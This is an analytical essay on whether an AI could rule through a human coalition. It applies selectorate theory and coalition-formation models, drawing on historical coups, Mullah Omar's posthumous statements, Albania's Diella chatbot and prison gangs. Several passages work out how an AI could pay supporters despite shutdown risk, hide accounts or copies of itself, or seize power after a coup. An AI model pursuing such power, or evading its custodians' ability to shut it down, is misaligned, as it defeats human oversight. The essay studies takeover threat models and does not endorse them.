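If the selectorate has 1,000 members, a defector has a 1 percent chance of keeping his place, and *g* is about 10.1. If it has only 20 members, his chance is 50 percent, and *g* is about 18.2. In the large selectorate, the ruler spends 101 of his 1,000 on supporters and keeps 899. Each supporter turns down an immediate 100 in favor of 10.1 a year, because the challenger would probably never pay him again.

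Now suppose the ruler is an AI, and each year there is a 30 percent chance that its custodians shut it down. If they do, its supporters get nothing more. The challenger is a human who does not face this risk. Supporters now value the AI's payment next year at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 of a payment today, so *g* a year from the AI is worth *g*/(1 − 0.63), or about 2.7*g*. The challenger's offer is still worth 100.9 with the large selectorate and 181.8 with the small one. To match it, the AI has to pay each supporter 37.3 a year in the first case and 67.3 in the second.

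| Yearly chance of a shutdown | Pay per supporter if S = 1,000 | Pay per supporter if S = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.1 | 18.2 |
| 10% | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| 30% | 37.3 | 67.3 |
| 50% | 55.5 | 100.0 |

The AI has 1,000 to divide among ten supporters, so it can pay them at most 100 each. With the small selectorate, it must pay the full 100 to keep them once the chance of a shutdown reaches 50 percent, and above that it can't pay them enough. With the large selectorate, it doesn't reach this limit until the chance is 99 percent. In this example, the AI can afford to keep its supporters if its chance of surviving the year is at least W/S. Each supporter weighs the risk that the AI disappears against the risk that its rival drops him. If the rival is very likely to drop him, he may do better to stay with the AI even if it probably won't last.

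The theory therefore predicts defection only under certain conditions, which an AI without soldiers does not necessarily meet. A human ruler's promises can also lapse when he dies. A king with a 10 percent chance of dying each year would have to pay the same 19.2 or 34.5 as an AI with that chance of being shut down, unless his heir honoured them.

Whether supporters would defect depends on who they are. An AI that hires people over the internet for routine work has a huge number to choose from. Anyone who replaced it would too, and might not keep the same workers. But suppose only twenty engineers can run the computers the AI needs, and any ruler would need ten of them. Those engineers have a good chance of keeping their places whoever wins, so they risk less by listening to other offers. An AI would have the most trouble buying loyalty from the people whose skills are hardest to find.

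The result also depends on the table's assumption that the AI's supporters lose everything after a shutdown. If the next ruler instead gave them the same chance of a place as everyone else, the price of loyalty with the small selectorate and a 30 percent risk would fall from 67.3 to 42.7, and the AI could afford its supporters however great the risk became. So promising to treat everyone kindly after a shutdown would make it cheaper for the AI to keep its supporters until then. A government that wanted supporters to leave early would have to treat early defectors better than those who stayed.

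### Starting without supporters

The argument so far concerns an AI that already rules, but an AI that starts with nothing is a challenger. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the incumbent always survives because he can match any challenger's best offer and still keep something for himself. The officials the AI wants to recruit would have to give up secure places with a human ruler for uncertain places with an AI that its custodians might shut down. According to the theory, they would have no reason to move unless the AI had a larger budget than the ruler or the ruler had become careless about paying his supporters.

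A digital actor's first years in power would be difficult too. According to *Building blocks of politics*, Bueno de Mesquita reported a later version of the theory in which leaders only gradually learn whom they can trust. As they do, they spend less on their coalition, and the probability of a coup or revolution falls. A digital actor that had just taken over would therefore have to pay its coalition the most when its custodians had perhaps the best chance of stopping it.

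The model may also make defection look harder than it would be. In the model, a challenger has to win over some of the incumbent's supporters and assemble a full winning coalition before the incumbent falls. An AI could fall without any challenger if one supporter told its custodians what it was doing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conjectured that if a challenger did not need a coalition of his own, rulers would take on more supporters than they needed, so that several would have to defect at once. Extra supporters would help an AI against people who merely left, but each could also inform on it. If each supporter has a 2 percent chance of informing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one informs is 18 percent with ten supporters and 33 percent with twenty.

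A large following would also be harder to keep loyal. As W grows, the ruler relies more on public goods, and supporters lose less by being outside the coalition because they get those goods anyway. A digital actor might be able to give millions of people free software or medical advice at little cost, but this would gain it little loyalty unless it could cut off people who disobeyed.

Supporters in this model compare what two leaders would pay them. *A Theory of Non Democratic Redistribution and Public Good Provision* describes citizens who also worry about ending up on the losing side. The incumbent and the challenger each make every citizen a promise, and the winner pays only a fraction of his promise to those who did not support him. Since one citizen's choice does not affect who wins, he gives more weight to the promise of the leader he expects to win. If he thinks the incumbent has a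 90 percent chance, the challenger has to promise him nine times as much as the incumbent does to gain his support.

This is the problem of the ten officers again. An AI could keep its supporters with modest promises if everyone expected it to win, but it could hardly promise enough if everyone expected its custodians to switch it off next month. Even a false rumour of a shutdown might cause defections if people thought others would believe it.

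### How well the theory fits real governments

The evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than its simple arithmetic might suggest. Researchers cannot observe W and S directly, and the indicators they use instead overlap heavily with common measures of democracy. It is therefore hard to tell whether a small coalition causes bad policy or whether dictatorships tend to have both.

Critics also found a flaw in the original tests. To separate the influence of coalition size from that of democracy in general, the tests controlled for only the part of democracy that W and S could not statistically account for. This gave coalition size credit for anything it shared with democracy. When the critics corrected this, W and S often had no relation to what leaders did, or had the opposite relation to the one the theory predicts. The theory's creators accepted that their method was wrong, but they ran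 new tests and maintained that coalition size does predict the amount of public and private goods leaders provide.

That dispute is mostly about how governments spend money. Two other objections are more directly about loyalty. One is that members of a small ruling group often have power of their own, from seniority or competence, and would not lose everything if their leader fell. Such people would be less loyal than the 10.1 in the example implies, and an AI would probably need some of them, because people with their own power are the most useful allies. The other is that dictatorships may have no institutional rules that determine who belongs to the selectorate. The problem is even worse for an AI leading an informal movement, because the movement would have no rule for who could replace whom.

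The figures are therefore not reliable forecasts of what an AI would have to pay. The reasoning behind them is more robust, because someone with a secure position elsewhere is easier to tempt away, and promises are worth less when the actor making them may soon disappear.

### When members of a ruling group turn on each other

A ruler's closest supporters can also remove him without an offer from a challenger. *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State (2008)* is mainly about how supporters can trust a new leader, but it cites Milan Svolik's finding that vulnerability to this inner circle may be what most determines how long authoritarian regimes last.

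In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008) analysed this danger in groups without institutions strong enough to enforce agreements. Under majority rule, any members who together have more than half of the group's power can expel the others and divide the spoils in proportion to their own power. Those who remain can then do the same to one another. Nobody can make a binding promise not to, so before joining an expulsion, each member has to consider whether he will be expelled next.

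Suppose three generals have powers 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them have more than half of the total power and could expel the third. But the stronger of the remaining two could then expel the weaker, who foresees this and refuses to take part. No general has more than half of the total on his own, so all three stay. Any three members are safe together as long as each is weaker than the other two combined.

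If a digital actor with power 0.1 joins the three generals, the generals still have almost all the power. They know they will be safe with one another after expelling it, so they expel it and take its share.

A weak member can do better in a different group. If the only other members are two generals with powers 4 and 5, a digital actor with power 2 keeps its place. The generals could easily expel it together, but the stronger general would then expel the weaker one, so the weaker one needs the digital actor to balance the stronger. The stronger general cannot expel anyone alone, because the other two have a combined power of 6.

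The weaker general's safety now depends on the digital actor's power. If someone froze most of its money and its power fell below 1, the general with 5 would be stronger than the other two combined and could expel them both. So the weaker general has a reason to protect the digital actor's accounts, even if he dislikes the actor.

More power does not always make a member safer. The table shows what happens when digital actors with different amounts of power join the generals, who have power 3, 4 and 5.

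| Power of the digital actor | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The three generals expel it |
| 2 | It and the generals with 3 and 4 expel the general with 5 |
| 10 | The three generals expel it |
| 13 | It expels all three generals |

With power 2, the AI is a better partner for the two weaker generals than their strongest colleague is. The three of them hold 9 of the 14 units of power and are safe together, and the general with power 4 gets four-ninths of the spoils instead of the third he would get with the other two generals. With power 10, the AI is stronger than any one general, but the generals together hold 12 of the 22 units. None of them could safely join it in a smaller group, because it would expel them next. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), the working paper that preceded the article, noted that the most powerful individuals may be left out of the ruling coalition.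 It also expected juntas of three to be more common than juntas of two.

In this example, an AI with power 10 would be safer if it gave up more than half of its power, because it would then be a more attractive partner than the general with 5. But the generals would have to believe that it had done so, and an AI could have hidden accounts or hidden copies of itself.

### How much power a coordinator has

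In this model, power is whatever helps a member win when the group splits. A general has troops, and a party boss has votes. It is less clear how much power a digital actor should be assigned. Its money counts only if banks still carry out its instructions during the dispute, and its messages count only if people act on them. If one of the generals controls the computers it runs on, its power in a fight against him may be close to zero, however much it contributed the day before. Seen this way, the digital actor is the member with a power of 0.1, and its supporters will expel it once they feel safe with one another.

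But adding up each member's power leaves out the coordinator's contribution. Armies can achieve more by attacking at the same time than by attacking separately, and whoever arranges this contributes without having any troops. Suppose there are two generals, with powers 4 and 5, and a digital actor that has no power of its own but increases the power of any side it joins by 50%.

If the general with power 5 attacks alone, the general with power 4 and the digital actor can resist him with 4 × 1.5 = 6, so he loses. The two generals could expel the digital actor together, but the stronger one could then expel the weaker one, so the weaker one refuses. The digital actor doesn't gain by helping either general expel the other, because the remaining general would no longer need it. All three stay together, even though the digital actor could not defeat either general on its own. In the original model,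 a member with no power could never protect the weaker general.

This version assumes that the digital actor will help the weaker general if he is attacked and that nobody can disconnect it first. It also assumes that the stronger general has no comparable adviser. As Lee pointed out, people can consult rival AI models, and competing companies may produce models of similar ability within months of each other. If the stronger general gets an equally good coordinator, he fights with 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 against 6, and expels both the weaker general and the AI protecting him.

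## The case that people would rule through the AI, or that it would stop needing them

A general who controls the computers an AI runs on can keep it running instead of expelling it, and decide what everyone else hears from it. The AI's followers might keep obeying for years without knowing that the orders were his. Other writers expect machines to take over the work of soldiers and officials, so that whoever commands the machines would not need followers. Either way, a human coalition around an AI would not last.

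### Orders the ruler never gave

When the First Emperor of China died on a journey in 210 BC, his chancellor Li Si and the eunuch Zhao Gao kept his death secret. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, they had meals brought to the imperial carriage as usual and used a load of salted fish to cover the smell of the body. They also forged a letter in which the emperor ordered his eldest son, Fusu, who was on the northern frontier with a large army, to kill himself. The general with him suspected a trick and urged him to ask for confirmation, but Fusu obeyed, and the conspirators put a younger brother on the throne.

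The conspirators needed only the imperial seal and control over who could approach the carriage. The Taliban similarly issued statements in Mullah Omar's name for two years after his death. An AI's custodian would have more options. He could send messages with its keys, hold back messages to and from it, or change its instructions or the model itself. He could also ask it the same question repeatedly and pass on only the answer he liked. If the AI gives that answer one time in ten, he has an 88 percent chance of getting it at least once in twenty tries. Because the AI would have written the answer itself, nobody could expose it as a fake by examining the text.

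Followers could require every order to carry a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. This would stop outsiders from forging orders. But if the key is on the computers the custodian controls, a valid signature shows only that the order came from those computers.

### The able vizier and the loyal one

Most rulers have had to trust somebody with powers like these. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a dictator's choice of a vizier, or chief minister. A competent vizier is more useful, but he is also better at judging which plots against the ruler would succeed, so he knows when he would gain from betrayal. Threats do little to stop him, because the ruler can punish him only if the plot fails.

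A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this matters most to weak rulers. A plotter asks the vizier for help, which would give the plot a 30 percent chance of success. The vizier gets 10 if he joins a successful plot, loses 10 if he joins a failed one, and keeps his salary of 2 if he refuses. A mediocre vizier can't tell whether the plot would succeed. Joining would bring him 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 on average, so he refuses. An able vizier can tell, and joins only if it would succeed, so the ruler falls 30 percent of the time with an able vizier and never with a mediocre one.

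An able vizier runs the country better, so the throne might be worth 110 to a ruler who has one and 100 to a ruler with a mediocre vizier. The able vizier is then worth hiring only if the chance of a successful plot is below about 9 percent. Egorov and Sonin concluded that a secure ruler can therefore risk hiring someone able, while a weak one does better with someone loyal and mediocre. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), a co-author of the paper called it a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues are building on it with a model in which the subordinate can try to take the ruler's place himself.

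If the AI is the ruler, the people who maintain it are its viziers, and it is a very weak ruler. The engineer who is best at keeping it running is also the best judge of whether an attempt to rewrite it would work, and an AI that he has rewritten will not punish him. The model implies that the AI should prefer less able engineers, but then it would break down more often and outsiders could hack it more easily. The AI may not get to choose its engineers, since whoever owns the computers hires the staff.

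A person who rules through an AI, as a sultan ruled through his vizier, has to decide how capable an AI he dares to use. Unlike a sultan, he can stage a thousand fake conspiracies, see how copies of the AI respond, and delete any version that joins in. But this works only if the AI can't tell a staged plot from a real one, and a capable AI is dangerous because it is good at telling them apart.

### Albania's virtual minister

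In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot named Diella as a member of his new cabinet. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, he said it would make all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free". Diella had begun that January as a virtual assistant that answered questions on the government's public services website. Rama later explained, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), that fair dealing is difficult in Albania because it is a country of cousins, while technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals.

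The presidential decrees gave Diella, the virtual minister, no powers and made Prime Minister Rama responsible for setting it up and operating it. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down these provisions. The court refused in October 2026 because the provisions concerned one person, Rama, and laid down no general rules that it could review. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court also found that the decrees had not made Diella a member of the cabinet. It called Diella a platform without legal personality that could not act independently and that served to process tender data faster.

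The judges also said that a technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace officials' legal powers. An official who uses AI stays responsible for what he does with it, and it must be possible to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated its data. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, as *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports.

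By law, people make the decisions, but what happens in practice is harder to establish. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reported that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear after its first year. Diella had no staff or budget of its own, and the state's information agency, AKSHI, ran it, so a bidder who wanted to influence Diella would have known to approach AKSHI. The agency's director was by then under house arrest in a case about rigged tenders. Prosecutors had investigated 19 of AKSHI's tenders, worth about 59 million euros, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). The contract to develop Diella was not among them, and 24 ore's *OCCRP* (2026), a summary of an investigation by a network of journalists, noted that there had been no convictions.

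Even Diella's face and voice belong to an actress, Anila Bisha. She had agreed to let the state use them for the website's assistant, but not for a minister, and she is suing for a million euros. A court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead. According to Ta Nea, Bisha complained that people now call her Diella and think she is a member of the government.

A critic in BiEPAG's *Albania’s AI Minister dilemma* (2025) saw the virtual minister as an extension of Rama's controlling leadership style. Rama has also begun to describe it more modestly. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had been the first country to introduce an AI "instrument".

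Diella is weak evidence about what a highly capable AI could do, because Rama gave it a title it had done nothing to win and no coalition depended on its help. But it shows that a government can give software an office while people keep all of that office's powers. To gain more than a title, an AI would have to get officials to follow its decisions when they could lawfully ignore them.

### Why custodians might leave it alone

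Custodians who control an AI's computers still can't make it give whatever orders they like, because its followers obey on the understanding that the orders are its own. If the followers find out that a custodian has been writing the orders, he keeps only the authority he had before. Suppose that running the AI honestly brings him 10 a year and that a single forged order would bring him an extra 40. With the discount factor of 0.9 from the earlier example, his honest income from next year onwards is worth 90 to him today. If being found out would end that income, the forgery pays only when the chance of discovery is below 44 percent. A custodian who meant to rule through an AI would also have to deceive many people for years, whereas Zhao Gao needed only one man to believe one letter.

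Several custodians would also have to agree on what to forge. Engineers can split a signing key among five people so that any three of them must cooperate to use it. Three who forged an order would have to share the gains and trust one another to keep quiet, and the other two would have good reason to expose them. Each of the five might prefer an AI that nobody controls to one that the others control. (They might have as much trouble agreeing to shut it down.)

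Custodians can also come to need the ruler they control. For most of the seven centuries before 1868, Japan's emperors had little power, and military rulers called shoguns governed in their place. The shoguns never abolished the emperor because their own title came from him. Lords from Satsuma and Chōshū eventually overthrew the last shogunate in the name of a fifteen-year-old emperor. This supports the view that a figurehead can be too useful to remove, but being hard to remove did not give the emperors the power to govern.

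A government that used an AI to run its payments and supplies might be in the shoguns' position, unable to do without the AI but still able to overrule it on whatever the government cared about most. The AI would have more real power if the people in charge of it no longer understood it well enough to predict what a change would do. They might then leave it alone for fear of breaking something, even if they disliked its decisions.

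### Rulers who need nobody

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could end even a dictator's dependence on other people. If AI systems and robots loyal to one person did the work of soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers, people could no longer limit what he did by refusing to cooperate. After taking power, he could replace even the people who had helped him.

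AI systems would not necessarily be so loyal, and the three authors expected pressure to make them follow the law, but they described two ways this could fail. In one, an army hurries to buy robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival power. The manufacturer trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders. In the other, the head of an AI company secretly has its systems made loyal to him, and has each generation build the same loyalty into the next, until some of them are running an army's weapons.

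A ruler would not have to replace everyone. In the game with ten officers, at least six must obey for the regime to survive. Suppose the ruler replaces some of the ten with machines that always obey, and the payoffs stay the same. A remaining officer does better by refusing only if he thinks each of his human colleagues is likely enough to refuse. The table shows how high that probability must be, assuming the colleagues decide independently.

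| Machines among the ten | Necessary chance that each human colleague refuses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 78% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 6 | Refusing can't bring down the regime |

With five machines, the five remaining officers could still bring down the regime, but only if all of them refused. Hardly anyone would risk refusing under those conditions. The ruler would therefore be much safer from his officers well before he could manage without them.

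In most of these scenarios a person gives the orders, but the argument also applies to an AI ruler. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar pointed out that people might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretended to share their aims, and that these systems might seize power for themselves after the coup succeeded. By then the systems would be doing the officers' jobs, so they would not have to win the officers over.

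*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could also lose power without a coup. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, that reason weakens, even if nobody plans it and no single AI is especially powerful. Each step can make the next more likely. A company that automates its work needs fewer employees, and a government that gets most of its revenue from such companies has less reason to listen to voters who want to slow automation.

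Some states already live largely on oil and need little tax from their citizens, and many of them are dictatorships. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so people who already control their government may be able to keep control after it stops needing their money. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army and ministries. If AI did that work too, people would have much less to withhold and would have to rely on laws they could no longer do much to defend.

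### What kind of power an AI would want

An AI might not care to sit at the top of a human hierarchy. John Wentworth's *Three Notions of "Power"* distinguishes three things that people call power, including dominance and bargaining power. The emperor Zhu Di, who ruled China from 1402 to 1424, had dominance, meaning that everyone in the empire expected him to win any contest over who had to back down. But he often gave foreign envoys more valuable gifts than the ones they brought as a sign of submission, so his dominance did not get him good bargains. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had bargaining power after Facebook bought the company for $1 billion, but Instagram had only 13 employees and few people took orders from him.

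Wentworth's last kind of power is the ability to actually get what one wants. Benjamin Jesty, an English farmer, protected his family from smallpox in 1774 by deliberately infecting them with cowpox, a much milder disease. Louis XV of France, who had far more authority and wealth, died of smallpox the same year. Louis could not have bought the protection Jesty had, because hardly anyone could tell a real remedy from the many false ones.

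Wentworth thought that dominance was a simple trick that evolved to spare animals harmful fights, and that very capable AI systems would rely on it much less than on the other two kinds of power. In the discussion below his essay, he added that an AI able to keep track of everything in a company would have no use for a hierarchy, since it could do all the work itself. On this view, an AI would pay people if it needed them and would not bother to rule them otherwise, so only a moderately capable AI would want to be the hub of a human coalition.

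A commenter objected that dominance underlies defence, law and taxes, so even highly intelligent agents will need it. Wentworth replied that a government could enforce property and contracts and leave everything else to markets, which would require one layer of dominance with no hierarchy beneath it. But a digital actor without force of its own would not control even that layer, so its bargaining power would depend on someone else's dominance.

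### Until the machines are built

To get that force, a digital actor would need people to make the robots, supply them with fuel and spare parts, and authorise their use. As of 2026, armies had automated only parts of this work, and every army still depended on its soldiers. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade said that it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots, without infantry. But soldiers steered the machines remotely, and other people had to arm, repair and transport them. The United States Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, required the weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

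People dispute how long this will last. In 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years, though others disagreed. They cited an estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could cut this to below $1, but robots that could match people at every task would first require much technical progress.

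The answer also depends on what the machines are for. Suppose a country makes 10,000 robot soldiers in the first year and doubles its output every year. Replacing an army of a million would take until the seventh year. A coup would take far fewer. Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening, and the first year's output would supply that many. But a few battalions could not collect taxes, run the railways or staff the factories that make more robots, so whoever seized power with them would still need many people to cooperate.

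If these writers are right, whether an AI could hold a human coalition together matters only until machines can replace the coalition's members. During that time, the AI would be asking its supporters to help make themselves unnecessary. A supporter would want more in return for his loyalty if a machine might replace him, just as he would if the AI might be shut down. A human rival with the same machines would be no more likely to keep him, but could still offer him a large payment immediately.

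The supporters could protect themselves by refusing to build the machines while the AI still needed them. But a technician who refuses alone loses his job to another technician, and the work continues.

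## Whether an absent ruler keeps obedience: the historical record

Until machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, an AI would have to govern through people it never meets. Some human rulers have been in a similar position, for a night or for years, while cut off from their troops, in hiding, ill, in prison or, in one case, dead. If obedience depended on the ruler's physical reach, people should have stopped obeying in these cases.

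### Rulers heard at a distance

In three failed coups, a ruler who was far away spoke to soldiers or the public by telephone, broadcast or video call.

| Ruler | Channel | Authority he already had | How people knew it was him | Who could use force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler, 20 July 1944 | Telephone call to one major | Dictator and supreme commander, to whom soldiers swore a personal oath | The major had met him, and a minister placed the call | The major's battalion, other army units and the SS |
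| De Gaulle, 23 April 1961 | Radio and television | President and wartime leader | His voice and face were famous, and national stations carried the speech | Rebel paratroopers in Algiers, and a much larger army that had mostly not joined them |
| Erdoğan, night of 15 July 2016 | Video call on live television | Elected president | Viewers saw his face on a well-known journalist's phone | Rebel units with tanks and aircraft, and the police and most of the army on his side |

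A bomb planted by Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg slightly wounded Hitler at his headquarters in East Prussia. Stauffenberg flew back to Berlin believing Hitler was dead. The plotters ordered the city's guard battalion, under Major Otto Ernst Remer, to seal off the government district, and Remer began to do so. Hans Wilhelm Hagen, a lieutenant who worked with the battalion, became suspicious. He wrote in a 1944 account, published in *Aus den Akten des 20. Juli* (1955), that he was troubled because the order announced that the army had taken over but named no new leader. He rode to the home of Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, and arranged for Remer to come. At about seven in the evening, Goebbels put Remer on the telephone to Hitler. By most accounts, Hitler asked whether Remer recognised his voice. Hitler then gave him command of all the army's troops in Berlin, and Remer promised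 to crush the coup.

The people in this story had reasons to embellish it. Martin Bormann, Hitler's secretary, noted in a memo printed with Hagen's report that Remer had at first been inclined to carry out all the plotters' orders. Remer had gone to Goebbels only after getting permission from his general, who was one of the plotters.

The call also achieved less than the story suggests. Heinemann (2020) points out in *Das Ende des Staatsstreichs* that the plotters' headquarters was about ten minutes' walk from Goebbels's home, but Remer's first soldiers did not arrive until shortly before midnight. By then, officers who worked in the building had already overpowered the plotters without a call from Hitler. The radio had been reporting since five o'clock that he was alive, and at nine the officers asked their chief, General Olbricht, what was going on. Olbricht, who was one of the plotters,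 could not give them a convincing answer, so they fetched weapons. Heinemann leaves open whether they acted from ambition, loyalty to their oath, anger at not having been told or fear of being on the wrong side.

The coup against Hitler failed mainly because people knew he was alive. Stauffenberg had always said that a coup had no chance while Hitler lived. In most military districts, the plotters' telex announcing his death arrived at the same time as the radio report that he had survived, and the commanders mostly waited. An AI in a similar crisis might gain more from convincing its supporters that it was still running than from giving any particular order.

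One of Hitler's orders failed the same night. General Friedrich Fromm, the commander of the army's home forces, had refused to join the plot, and the plotters had locked him up. Hitler had replaced him with Heinrich Himmler and ordered that nobody obey Fromm. But when the loyal officers freed Fromm, he took charge again, and soldiers from Remer's battalion shot Stauffenberg and three other plotters on his orders. Fromm's presence was enough to get them to obey, though they may not have known that Hitler had dismissed him.

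In April 1961, retired generals who opposed independence for Algeria used about a thousand paratroopers to seize the key points of Algiers in three hours. De Gaulle had to reach thousands of soldiers at once, so on the second evening he appeared on television in his old uniform and forbade every soldier to carry out any of the generals' orders. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on battery-powered transistor radios. Many refused to follow the rebels, and some locked up their officers. The rebels' leader, General Maurice Challe, surrendered three days after the speech.

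Unlike Hitler's call, the broadcast made the order common knowledge among soldiers who listened together in their barracks. But they also had little wish to fight for the generals. In January, three-quarters of French voters had approved self-determination for Algeria, and a successful putsch would probably have kept the conscripts at war for longer. Before de Gaulle spoke, the commander in Oran had already refused to join, and police in Paris had arrested a general and several other officers. De Gaulle was asking the conscripts to do what many of them already wanted to do, and he made it lawful and gave them reason to expect that others would do the same. A hub can be useful in this way, but this is much easier than getting people to fight a war they want to leave.

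During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, soldiers blocked bridges in Istanbul and forced a presenter on state television to announce that they had taken power. President Erdoğan, who was on holiday on the coast, made a video call to the news channel CNN Türk shortly after midnight, and the journalist Hande Fırat held her phone up to the camera. He asked people to go out to the squares and airports. Huge crowds did so, although soldiers fired on some of them, and about 250 people died resisting the coup.

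This is the best evidence among the three coups that people will risk their lives at the request of someone on a screen, but it is hard to say how many went out because of the call. The prime minister had already denounced the coup on television, mosques called people into the streets over loudspeakers, and the opposition parties sided with the government. Armed police fought the rebels, who had started hours early because they feared discovery. Erdoğan also flew to Istanbul and appeared in person before dawn.

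A less famous call that night had a clearer effect. A rebel general was on his way to take over the headquarters of the special forces, whose commander was elsewhere. The commander telephoned a sergeant there, Ömer Halisdemir, and ordered him to kill the general. Halisdemir shot him, and the general's men then killed Halisdemir. He could hardly have expected to survive, and his commander could not have forced him to do it. But he knew his commander and had served in an army where people carried out such orders.

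All these calls depended on people recognising a voice or a face. That was reasonable proof in 2016, when hardly anyone could fake a live video call. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million to fraudsters who had imitated his colleagues in a video meeting. A digital actor has even less proof of identity to offer, since anyone can copy its voice or writing style, and its custodians might hold its signing key.

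### A name without a man, and a man without power

Mullah Omar's followers had no voice or face to recognise him by. He founded the Taliban, and in 1996 a gathering of Afghan clerics named him commander of the faithful, a religious title that gave him a claim to every fighter's loyalty. He went into hiding after the Taliban lost power in 2001. He died in April 2013, but the few leaders who knew kept it secret and went on issuing statements in his name. In 2014, al-Qaeda publicly renewed its oath of loyalty to him. The Taliban did not admit his death until July 2015, after the Afghan government announced it.

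Statements in Omar's name reached followers through spokesmen and the Taliban's website, and followers had no other evidence that the statements were genuine. Living commanders controlled the fighters. Omar's deputy, Akhtar Mansour, ran the movement, so people who thought they were obeying Omar were obeying Mansour. Omar's name was still useful to Mansour, because nobody could openly compete to succeed Omar while he was supposed to be alive. When Omar's death became public, his son and brother at first refused to accept Mansour as leader, and a breakaway faction fought Mansour's men. But most of the movement held together, and it captured the city of Kunduz two months after the announcement.

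The secrecy had caused trouble even before then. A group of Uzbek militants who went over to the Islamic State in early 2015 justified it partly by saying that nobody had seen Omar for 13 years. A ruler who never appears is vulnerable to this complaint because a rival can always ask for proof that he exists, and Mansour had none.

Omar's name kept its authority for two years after his death, and during that time the authority belonged to whoever wrote the statements in his name. His case often appeals to people who think an AI could rule without a body, since his followers managed without even a living leader, but it supports at least as well the view that people would rule through the AI.

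António de Oliveira Salazar, the dictator of Portugal and its prime minister since 1932, lost power while he was incapacitated but kept his official residence. In September 1968 he was in a coma after a fall and then a stroke, and the president appointed Marcelo Caetano to replace him. Salazar unexpectedly recovered enough to hold conversations and lived for almost two more years. Reportedly nobody told him that he had lost his job. Ministers visited him as if to discuss government business, and he is supposed to have told a French journalist in 1969 that Caetano was a capable man who unfortunately did not want to join the government. It is uncertain how much of the pretence Salazar believed, and some of these stories may have been embellished.

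Caetano did not need to use force against Salazar. The president had publicly named Caetano prime minister, so officials, soldiers and the secret police all knew whom the others would now obey. Once they had someone else to coordinate on, Salazar's thirty-six years of authority did not help him. He could reach the country only through his visitors, who could listen politely and do nothing.

An AI's custodians could deceive it in the same way, by leaving it running, letting it give orders and sending it false reports that people had obeyed. An AI with access to bank records, cameras or ordinary citizens could check these reports, but only if its custodians did not control what it received from those sources. Otherwise, it might go on giving orders that had no effect while someone else governed the country, as Caetano did.

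### Bosses in prison

Yudkowsky and Soares compared an AI without hands to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The Mexican Mafia, a Southern California prison gang, is a well-studied example. The economist Alex Tabarrok, quoted in Legal Insurrection, put its full membership at perhaps 150 to 300. Yet it taxes hundreds of street gangs, many of them larger, at 10 to 30 percent of their revenue.

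The prison gang taxes drug dealers through its control of jails rather than through persuasive messages. According to Skarbek's *Governance and Prison Gangs* (2011), it has a great deal of control over inmates in the Los Angeles county jails, and dealers pay because they expect to end up there. A dealer who refuses can stay safe on the street for years, but the gang's followers will be waiting for him in jail when he is arrested.

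Suppose a dealer owes a prison gang $10,000 this year, and would give $60,000 to avoid the beating he would get in jail if he did not pay. He is better off paying if his chance of going to one of the gang's jails is above one in six. If a police crackdown raises that chance from 10 to 20 percent, paying becomes his better choice. *Counterproductive punishment* (Lessing 2017) uses a formal model to show that crackdowns can reduce crime overall and still help prison gangs recruit, and that shorter sentences can offset the effect on recruitment.

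The Mexican Mafia's threats from prison work only on certain people. An ordinary shopkeeper doesn't expect to go to jail, and he can call the police if someone threatens him. A dealer in a region where another gang controls the jails can also ignore the Mexican Mafia's demands. Skarbek argues in *Criminal Extortion* that extortion from behind bars depends on the victim and his business as well as on the inmates' power in prison.

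Lessing describes prison gangs in California and the Southwest whose leaders divide up drug territory and order killings, often while they are in maximum-security lockdown. Other prisoners and street gang members carry out the beatings and other punishments for them, and anyone who refused would risk punishment himself. This third-party punishment supports the argument that a hub needs hardly any strength of its own. But the people who inflict the punishment are physically present, and their victim cannot leave because he is held by the state's walls and police, which the gang does not have to provide.

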